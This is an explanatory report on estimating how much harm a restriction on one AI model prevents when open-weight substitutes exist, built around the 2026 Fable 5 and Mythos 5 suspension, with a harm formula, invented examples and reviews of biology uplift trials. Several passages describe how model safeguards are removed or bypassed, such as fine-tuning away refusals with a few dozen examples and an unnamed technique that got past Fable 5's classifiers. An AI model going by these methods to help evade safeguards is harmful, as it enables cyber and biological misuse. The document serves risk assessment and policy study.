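# Estimating the harm prevented by restricting one AI model when open alternatives exist

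## Why substitutes matter when one AI model is restricted

Governments and AI companies sometimes restrict a capable AI model to stop people from using it for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. How much harm a restriction prevents depends on both the model and what a would-be attacker could use instead.

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two newest models from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Dozens of security executives and researchers objected in an open letter that other models could do the work that had worried officials, including Kimi K2.7, which SC Media described as an open-source Chinese model. Anthropic is not a neutral party, but it did compare the models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5*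 (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

### Open-weight and closed models

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how a model responds to what a user types. If a model is *open-weight*, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. If it is *closed*, the developer keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through services the developer controls, such as a chat website. News reports often call open-weight models "open source". As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), that term traditionally means that the code and data are released too. Many developers of "open" models withhold the code and data, but an attacker can run and modify a model with the weights alone.

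GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). It fits on one hard drive, but running it takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people would rent the hardware or use a company that hosts the model.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses control of them, because people can copy them, repost them and run them on private machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that taking down the download page can slow the spread but cannot undo the release. Licences add little protection, and Özcan and colleagues cite the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use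 but whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. In refusal training, for instance, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can undo the refusals. Researchers have tried to make these safeguards resist tampering, but when AISI reviewed their methods, a few dozen training examples were enough to defeat them within minutes.

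Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data protects against malicious retraining better than adding defences afterwards, because there is less for retraining to recover. In joint research with Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, AISI found that removing harmful material beforehand could be more than ten times as effective.

How well this works for hacking is less clear. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points,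 but the released version still scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3. Hacking ability probably comes with general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove.

Other safeguards run outside the model, on computers that the developer controls. With Fable 5, for example, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. When they flag one, an older and weaker Claude model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happens in under 5% of sessions. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests. Developers can also ban accounts and check who their customers are.

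All of this requires the user's requests to reach the developer, and a person running a downloaded copy sends the developer nothing. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but the user can leave it off. OpenAI will probably detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) observes, but nobody can ban someone from a model on their own machine. When AISI ran cyber tests on recent open-weight models, safeguards hardly interfered, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

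Safeguards on closed models also fail, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to people who try to get around its protections. But the developer of a closed model can repair a failure for every user, which no developer can do for copies that people have already downloaded. After the June report on Fable 5, for example, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and every user got the new version.

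### What each form of restriction takes away

Withholding a model altogether keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. The United States has a temporary version of this, a voluntary scheme set up by an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. DW reported that developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

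With vetted access, the developer chooses who can use the model. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to the members of Project Glasswing, a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. As long as the vetting works, attackers can't use the model at all, but neither can defenders outside the group.

A developer can also release a model to everyone with strong safeguards, in which case an attacker loses only certain answers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards on and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. When a classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, so Anthropic itself supplies the substitute, and the classifier doesn't prevent any harm that an attacker can still do with Opus 4.8's help. The safeguards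 also affect honest users, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

A suspension order removes a model that people are already using. Attackers lose only the help they could get from it with its safeguards in place, which is easy to overestimate. The general public never had access to Mythos 5, so suspending it took nothing from attackers outside the vetted group. Suspending Fable 5 took away whatever harmful help was getting past its safeguards, along with all the ordinary programming and research people were doing with it.

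### Uplift and counterfactual uplift

*Uplift* is how much a tool increases a person's chance of completing a task. Suppose 100 visitors each have to drive across an unfamiliar city within an hour. With only road signs, 40 arrive in time. With the best navigation app 90 do, and with a free rival app 85 do. The best app gives an uplift of 50 percentage points over road signs alone.

If the maker withdraws the app and the drivers all switch to the free one, only 5 fewer of them arrive in time. The free app is the *substitute*, the best other tool they could use. The 5-point difference is the *counterfactual uplift* of the withdrawn app, meaning its uplift over the substitute rather than over having no app.

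The best app's counterfactual uplift depends on the task. Suppose the free app has a poor map of the old town, and only 45 of the 100 drivers would find an address there with it. The best app's uplift is then 45 points for those addresses, even though neither app has changed.

AI models differ from task to task in the same way. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who led the June letter, describes the ability that seems to have alarmed the White House as producing a "proof of concept", a demonstration that an attacker could exploit a particular flaw. The signatories held that several other models could do that, but Stamos said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) takes a similar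 view of GLM-5.2, which did well in independent tests on specific tasks of finding and investigating security flaws. Those tests do not show that it matches the Mythos models at building attacks.

A model's uplift also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Anthropic's launch announcement describes uplift as help that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources", and gives an internet search engine as an example of such a source. The same model will show much more uplift over a search engine, which is a weak substitute, than over GLM-5.2.

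A substitute can be an open-weight model, a rival company's closed model, or a skilled accomplice. Open-weight models get most of the attention because no later restriction can take them away and they are often cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### The models that recur

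Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns the same eight models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Weights | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Closed | None |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Closed | Vetted partners only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Closed | None |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Closed | Strong safeguards; suspension from 12 June, return on 1 July |
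| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Closed | Vetted partners only; suspension from 12 June, gradual return from late June |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Open | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 28 August 2026 | Open | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026, weights by 5 November | Open | None |

Developers of open-weight models usually sell access first and publish the weights later. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights three days later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. Until the weights are published, the developer can still filter requests and ban users, so a regulator who wants to know when a substitute was beyond all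 control should count from the release of the weights.

Because of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before releasing the model, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, so it exempts nearly everyone a regulator would worry about.

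### Two views of a restriction

Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware noted that, within a week, the most capable model many people outside the United States could legally use was a free download from a company on the US trade blacklist. This could suggest that restrictions are pointless, because attackers will switch to the free model and only law-abiding people, including those who defend computer systems, will go without. The signatories of the June letter complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

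If Kimi K2.7 is good enough for attackers, the critics need to explain why it is not good enough for defenders. They can reply that the order removed Fable 5 for every purpose, while officials were worried about one ability that many models share. The order therefore took away everything Fable 5 does well, but its benefit came only from restricting an ability in which Fable 5 is no better than its rivals. This reply seems right for finding simple flaws, but it would not apply to the autonomous attacks that, by Stamos's own account, only the Mythos models could carry out.

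The opposing view is that a few months' delay can matter a great deal. AISI found leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It calls this lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. The gap may be shorter on general ability, where *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

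The value of those months depends on how much closed models improved during them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, but it matched models from before those jumps on AISI's tests. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether later open-weight models would make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but placed its overall abilities near those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

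Delaying attackers only helps if defenders can use the time, so the form of the restriction matters. Vetted access lets defenders look for flaws with the model that attackers lack. The June suspension took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders too, so even someone who highly values delay has reason to dislike the suspension.

Restricting a model might also slow the development of its substitutes. Companies can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to detect attempts at it. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8; Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Nobody has shown how much of the catching up happens through distillation. If much of it does, substitutes may take longer to match a model like Mythos Preview, whose answers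 only a vetted group saw, than they took to match models that anyone could query.

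## What a regulator has to estimate

Supporters and critics of the June suspension disagree mostly about how much worse the substitutes were, how long they would stay worse, and what defenders could have done in the meantime. A regulator can estimate each separately and then combine the estimates into a figure for the harm a restriction prevents.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for estimating *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond a stated baseline. They were writing about the release of open-weight models, and they compared these with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Researchers disagreed so sharply about open-weight models, they thought, partly because each study covered a different part of the problem. A complete analysis has six steps:

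1. Identify the threat. The analyst says what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malicious programs need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Attackers were using automated tools to find software flaws long before they had language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws.
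4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning anything attackers can do with open-weight models that they could not do with the tools they already had.
5. Judge how easily defences can adapt. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on the automated discovery of software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Their assessment is out of date because it covered the models of early 2024. But their stated assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools still matters.

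Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven, including the ones on cyberattacks and biological weapons, had no evidence on marginal risk. The biological study, by Gopal and colleagues, examined what people could learn about dangerous pathogens from an open-weight model but did not check how much of it they could have found on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the six studies could not show by themselves that open-weight models had made anything more dangerous, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

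The US government was preparing its own report on open-weight models at the time, NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult" and recommended monitoring instead. The evidence has been slow to improve. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

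A regulator who wants to restrict a closed model has to reverse the comparison and ask what the closed model adds to the open-weight models that people already have. The six steps work in that direction too. But the regulator also has to weigh the model's benefits against its risks and count what people lose when it is withheld, which Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not do.

### Three baselines

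The regulator also has to choose a baseline, and there are at least three candidates.

One possible baseline is a world without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline for nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating yearly losses first with little or no AI and then with it. This comparison is useful for estimating how much more dangerous AI has made the world, but not for estimating how much harm a restriction prevents, because attackers who lose access to one model can still use the others.

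Another baseline is the set of models on the market on the day of the decision. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these two baselines "pre-AI" and "post-AI", and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The post-AI baseline is much closer to what a regulator needs, but it leaves out models released after the decision. If a better open-weight model comes out in the third month of a six-month restriction, an estimate using this baseline will overstate what the restriction achieves from then on.

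The remaining baseline is the best substitute available at each later date. It is the right one for estimating the effect of a restriction, but also the hardest to use, because it requires a forecast of how fast substitutes will improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns that if companies count models their competitors have yet to release, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. That is a good reason to stop companies from using the forecast as an excuse, but a regulator who cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing its weights still has to count the next release.

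I think the no-AI figure is still worth keeping alongside.

A baseline built from existing models rises with every release, so total risk can grow a great deal even though each new model seems to add little.

### The formula

For each type of attacker, the regulator needs four numbers: how many attempts these attackers make each month, what share of those attempts would get usable help from the model despite its safeguards, how much more likely they are to succeed with the model than with the substitute, and how much harm a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the harm prevented in one month. The regulator adds up the monthly results until the substitute catches up, then adds the totals for all types of attacker.

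In symbols:

H = Σₖ Σₜ Nₖ × aₖ × (mₖ − sₖ(t)) × Dₖ

Here k is the type of attacker and t is the month, running from 1 to the length of the capability lag. N is the number of attempts per month, a is the share of those attempts that get usable help, m is the chance of success with the model, s(t) is the chance of success with the best substitute in month t, and D is the harm per success.

Most of the terms in this formula are standard. Murray and colleagues also multiply the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage. The formula here differs from theirs in using a substitute as the baseline and in accounting for safeguards.

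A regulator has to consider each type of attacker separately because a model that greatly helps a beginner may add nothing for a professional, or the reverse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for often not making clear whether their danger thresholds refer to beginners or professionals.

The share a is less simple than it looks, because safeguards more often delay people than stop them outright. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and recording how long it takes them. The developer adds this delay to the time the misuse attempt would otherwise take, and estimates how many beginners would be willing to spend that long on it.

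The formula also assumes that attackers make the same number of attempts with or without the model. That may be wrong, since people who would not otherwise have tried might do so if a very good model were available. In that case the regulator should estimate the total harm with the model available and subtract the total harm without it, as Clymer and colleagues do.

### An invented example

Suppose attackers of a single type make 1,000 attempts a month (all numbers here are invented). They succeed 1% of the time without AI, 4% with the best open-weight substitute, and 6% with a new closed model. The substitute will match the closed model in six months.

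| Comparison | Average advantage of the model | Share who get usable help | Extra successes in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 points | All | 300 |
| Substitute that stays at 4% | 2 points | All | 120 |
| Substitute that climbs steadily from 4% to 6% | 1 point | All | 60 |
| The same climbing substitute, with safeguards | 1 point | A quarter | 15 |

An official who says that the model will cause 300 successful attacks and a critic who says that restricting it will prevent only 15 could be using the same data. The official assumes that attackers would otherwise have no model, while the critic compares the model with what they would use instead and finds 60 extra successes. Safeguards already prevent 45 of those, so a restriction can prevent only the other 15.

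A restriction's benefit also depends on how soon it takes effect. If the gap closes steadily, it is widest at the start, and more than half of the benefit comes in the first two months. A regulator who takes two months to act therefore loses most of that benefit.

Real substitutes improve in jumps, when a developer publishes new weights. The figure before safeguards is 120 if the only jump comes at the end of the six months, but it could be close to zero if a big jump comes in the second week.

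### Delay and prevention

A capability lag is a length of time, and by itself it is a poor measure of how much harm a restriction prevents. A six-month delay prevents no harm if nobody attempts an attack during those months.

It also matters whether attackers can wait. Criminals who extort companies by locking their files attack month after month, so if the restriction makes them less effective for six months, it prevents some attacks altogether. But a group planning one large attack can wait for the substitute. The restriction then only postpones the harm, unless in the meantime the police catch the group, the group loses interest, or the target becomes harder to attack.

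Delay could be most valuable for making targets harder to attack. Suppose vetted defenders use the restricted model during the six months to fix software flaws, and as a result attackers succeed 5% of the time rather than 6% for a year after the substitute catches up. That prevents another 120 successful attacks (1,000 attempts a month × 12 months × 1 percentage point), eight times as many as the restriction prevents directly. Safeguards don't reduce this number, because by then attackers are using an open-weight model without effective safeguards.

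Those 120 can be attributed to the restriction only if defenders would not have done the same work after a public release. They might have, since a public release gives the model to every defender, not just a chosen few. Attributing them to vetted access is more plausible when the public version blocks security work, as Fable 5's classifiers do, or when defenders need to finish before attackers start.

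Now suppose the public has a version with safeguards, vetted defenders have one without, and the regulator suspends both for six months. The suspension prevents 15 successful attacks but stops the defenders from preventing 120 others, for a net increase of 105.

That estimate makes the suspension look somewhat worse than it is, because defenders have substitutes too. If they could do half the work with an open-weight model, they would lose only 60, and the suspension would cause 45 more attacks.

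### Diversion

So far the example has assumed that every attacker who loses the model switches to the best substitute. When two companies want to merge, competition authorities can measure a similar kind of switching with the diversion ratio. This is the share of customers leaving one company's product after a price rise who would switch to the other company's product, rather than buy elsewhere or stop buying. The ratio can be low even when the two products look very similar, because customers may not know about the rival product or may find switching inconvenient.

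For a restricted model, *diversion* is the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute instead of giving up. In the version of the example where the substitute stays at 4% and there are no safeguards, successes fall from 60 a month to 40 if everyone switches, so the restriction prevents 120 over six months. If a quarter of the attackers give up, successes fall to 30 a month and the restriction prevents 180. The restriction also keeps preventing attacks after the substitute has caught up, for as long as the attackers who gave up stay away.

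*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a company can safely weaken its safeguards once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Doing so would leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold. The same conditions determine diversion, or how completely a substitute replaces a restricted model.

Attackers have to know about the substitute. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always do, and suggest that some would choose a famous model over a more helpful one. Switching also has to be easy. They think it usually is, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one could be relatively hard. Lastly, the two models must be no more useful together than apart. They think this is unlikely, because an attacker could use each model for the parts of the job it does best.

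If any of these conditions fails, restricting the model prevents more harm than the formula implies. Assuming that all attackers switch to the best substitute therefore gives a cautious estimate of the harm prevented. Regulators need evidence to determine how attackers actually behave when they lose access.

### Where averages mislead

A test that scores each step of an attack separately can understate how much two models differ in their ability to complete the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and every one of them has to work. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack 82% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 12% of the time.

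How often a model completes a task also depends on how its failures are spread across the steps. On a 20-step task, a model that is 95% reliable at every step finishes about 36% of the time. A model that is perfect at 19 steps but always fails the last one also averages 95%, yet it never finishes. If the substitute has this weakness and the restricted model can do all 20 steps, their averages differ by only five points, but only the restricted model can complete the attack.

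Murray and colleagues multiply the chances of the necessary steps in this way. They also asked language models to play experts and estimate how AI would change each number. The models' explanations often mentioned narrow bottlenecks. According to the explanations for attacks on large infrastructure, the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated ways of exploiting flaws, but a model able to solve every task in the benchmarks probably could.

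This argument has limits. Attackers can often retry a failed step or do it themselves. They may also have more than one method. If two independent methods each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 75%. A step that stops a beginner with a chatbot may not stop a skilled criminal, so a regulator has to work out which attackers it would stop.

Averages also mislead about harm, because one rare attack can account for most of the expected damage. Suppose each of the 15 successes in the example would do $50,000 of damage, for a total of $750,000, and one other group attempts a single attack that would do $10 billion. If the restriction lowers that group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $10 million of expected damage, over 13 times as much as the 15 successes combined, but the change in probability is far too small for anyone to measure.

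Murray and colleagues asked nine human experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In simulations based on their answers, the average loss was higher than the loss in three-quarters of the outcomes, because a few very bad outcomes raised the average.

The problem is worse for biological weapons because there have been hardly any attacks to count. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to convert test results into estimates of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask, for example, how much likelier a lone terrorist would be to cause an epidemic if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The answer depends heavily on how many people would ever try to cause one, which no test of a model can measure.

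### Which inputs matter most

Starting from the last row of the invented example, where the restriction prevents 15 successes, a regulator can change one input at a time.

| Change | Successes prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Attackers make 2,000 attempts a month | 30 |
| The substitute catches up in 3 months | 7.5 |
| The substitute catches up in 12 months | 30 |
| Only 5% of attackers get past the safeguards | 3 |
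| All attackers get past the safeguards | 60 |
| The substitute starts at 5% | 7.5 |
| The substitute starts at 2% | 30 |
| A quarter of blocked attackers give up | 34 during the lag, and more afterwards |
| Defenders cut later success by 1 point for a year | 135 |

The table omits the success rate without AI because that rate would matter only if some blocked attackers carried on without any AI.

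Defenders' work affects the estimate most, mainly because its effects last twice as long as the lag and apply to every attacker. Even if that work lowered attackers' success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, losing it would add 12 successful attacks, nearly as many as the restriction prevents directly. A regulator should therefore find out whether defenders have the model and what they are doing with it before debating whether the lag is four months or seven.

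The number of attackers and the damage they do are probably the hardest inputs to estimate. The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities like these than about chances of success, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. A regulator can make some decisions without them. In the full-suspension example, the direct benefit and the defenders' loss are both proportional to the number of attempts and the harm per success. Doubling either one doubles both the benefit and the loss, so the suspension still does more harm than good. A regulator does need the absolute numbers to weigh a restriction against the losses it causes ordinary users, or to compare different types of attack.

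Small errors in the estimated chances of success can change the result a lot, because the formula uses the difference between the chance with the model and the chance with the substitute. Suppose a regulator estimates these at 6% and 4%. If both true rates are 5%, each estimate is off by only one point, but the restriction would prevent nothing.

Smaller differences also require larger trials to detect. At the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial needs roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% without AI and 6% with the model. For the same chance of detecting the difference between 4% with the substitute and 6% with the model, it needs roughly 1,900 in each group.

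## Randomised trials of how much a model helps people

The formula for prevented harm uses two success rates, one with the restricted model and one with the best substitute. The most direct way to measure them is to give each tool to a different group, set everyone the same task and count how many in each group finish. Researchers have run several of these "uplift trials" in biology and a few in hacking. Most compare AI with the internet, but the case for a restriction depends on how the restricted model compares with other AI.

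### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually recruit people with no expertise in the task, because the main worry is that AI will let beginners do what only experts could do before. They randomly assign each participant to a group, or *arm*. In the simplest design, one arm gets AI models and the internet, and the control arm gets the internet alone. The difference between the two arms' success rates is the estimated uplift.

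People who choose to use AI may also be more motivated or more able, making it impossible to tell how much of their success came from the model. Random assignment spreads such people across the groups with and without the model. Chance can still put more of them in one group, but this matters less as the trial gets bigger.

Researchers should also name the main outcome before they start. A team that measures twenty things and picks the most striking one afterwards will probably find a "significant" difference even if the model has no effect.

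Researchers running a trial also have to decide whether to switch the model's safeguards off. Doing so lets them measure what the model can do for someone who has already got past the safeguards. If they leave the safeguards on, they measure the combined effect, and the result goes out of date whenever the developer changes a filter. A regulator can more easily use a result measured with safeguards off, because the formula has a separate term for the share of attempts that get usable help.

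The public record of these trials is incomplete. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. The interviews covered 16 studies, three of which the researchers did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. Six of the 16 studies were mainly about biology, and the median study had 110 participants.

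The early biology studies mostly covered planning and looking things up. RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI each published one in 2024, neither involving laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic ran trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and saw notable uplift in plans for acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its stricter safety classification of Claude Opus 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

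### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial, this one in a real laboratory. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 76 to the internet arm and 77 to the AI arm.

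The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

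The internet arm could use search engines, YouTube and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to an arm. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

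The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which involved cells, DNA and virus. Five people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm succeeded in all three.

| Outcome | Internet | AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
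| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

A 95% interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. All six intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to any of these outcomes. But the trial did not show that AI is useless to a novice, because the interval for the main outcome extends to a difference of almost 7 points, which would double the internet arm's success rate.

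Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, in which case 75 people per arm would have been enough. Outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With success rates so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

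AI helped most clearly with keeping cells alive. The AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet arm. This difference was statistically significant, but the trial tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if AI had no effect, there would be up to about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. Excluding people who missed sessions also partly undoes the random assignment, because those who remained may differ between the two arms.

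After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI probably helped people start and get further, though few reached the end.

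Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones.

### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer, and found much larger effects. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects like English and psychology, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI.

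Participants with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets. Four results show the range:

| Task set | Participants | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Two per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on working with pathogens | Two per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task | 15 | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | 15 | 58.2% | 53.4% |

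The headline figure is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of the odds of a right answer. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high and still a big effect.

The sample is small. The ten participants without technical backgrounds gave nearly 400 answers to about 200 questions, but this is much weaker evidence than one answer each from 400 people. If two of the ten happened to be unusually good at getting help from a chatbot, they would affect the results on six of the eight task sets. The ten also switched between conditions in a fixed order, not at random.

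Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology and pathogen questions.

The models' safeguards were on. An automated system labelled the participants' notes and found no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards for 89.6% of the participants with AI. Its labels are probably not very reliable, because it also found model refusals in the notes of 22% of the participants working without AI.

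### Why the two results differ

On a computer task, the model can often produce the whole answer. The best models working alone beat novices with AI on most of the task sets. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%, so many of them would have done better by copying its answers. In a laboratory, somebody still has to spend weeks handling the cells, noticing when they look unhealthy and starting again.

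The laboratory trial's main outcome was also much harder to improve, because a participant had to succeed at three tasks. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 45%, the chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4% to 9.1%. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each arm to detect that reliably, so a trial of 153 people could easily miss a real benefit at each task.

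The long virology exercise suggests that the measured benefit of AI depends heavily on what the control group has. All the participants, with or without AI, received the research paper that described the method they needed, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search. The exercise had only 15 participants, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with one good document substituting for most of the help the models could offer.

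The laboratory trial is more relevant than the computer study for a regulator estimating the chance that a novice completes a biological attack. But it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require anyone to combine the steps into one project. The computer study is better evidence about planning and troubleshooting, so an average of the two results would not be a useful estimate of either outcome.

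### Trials in hacking

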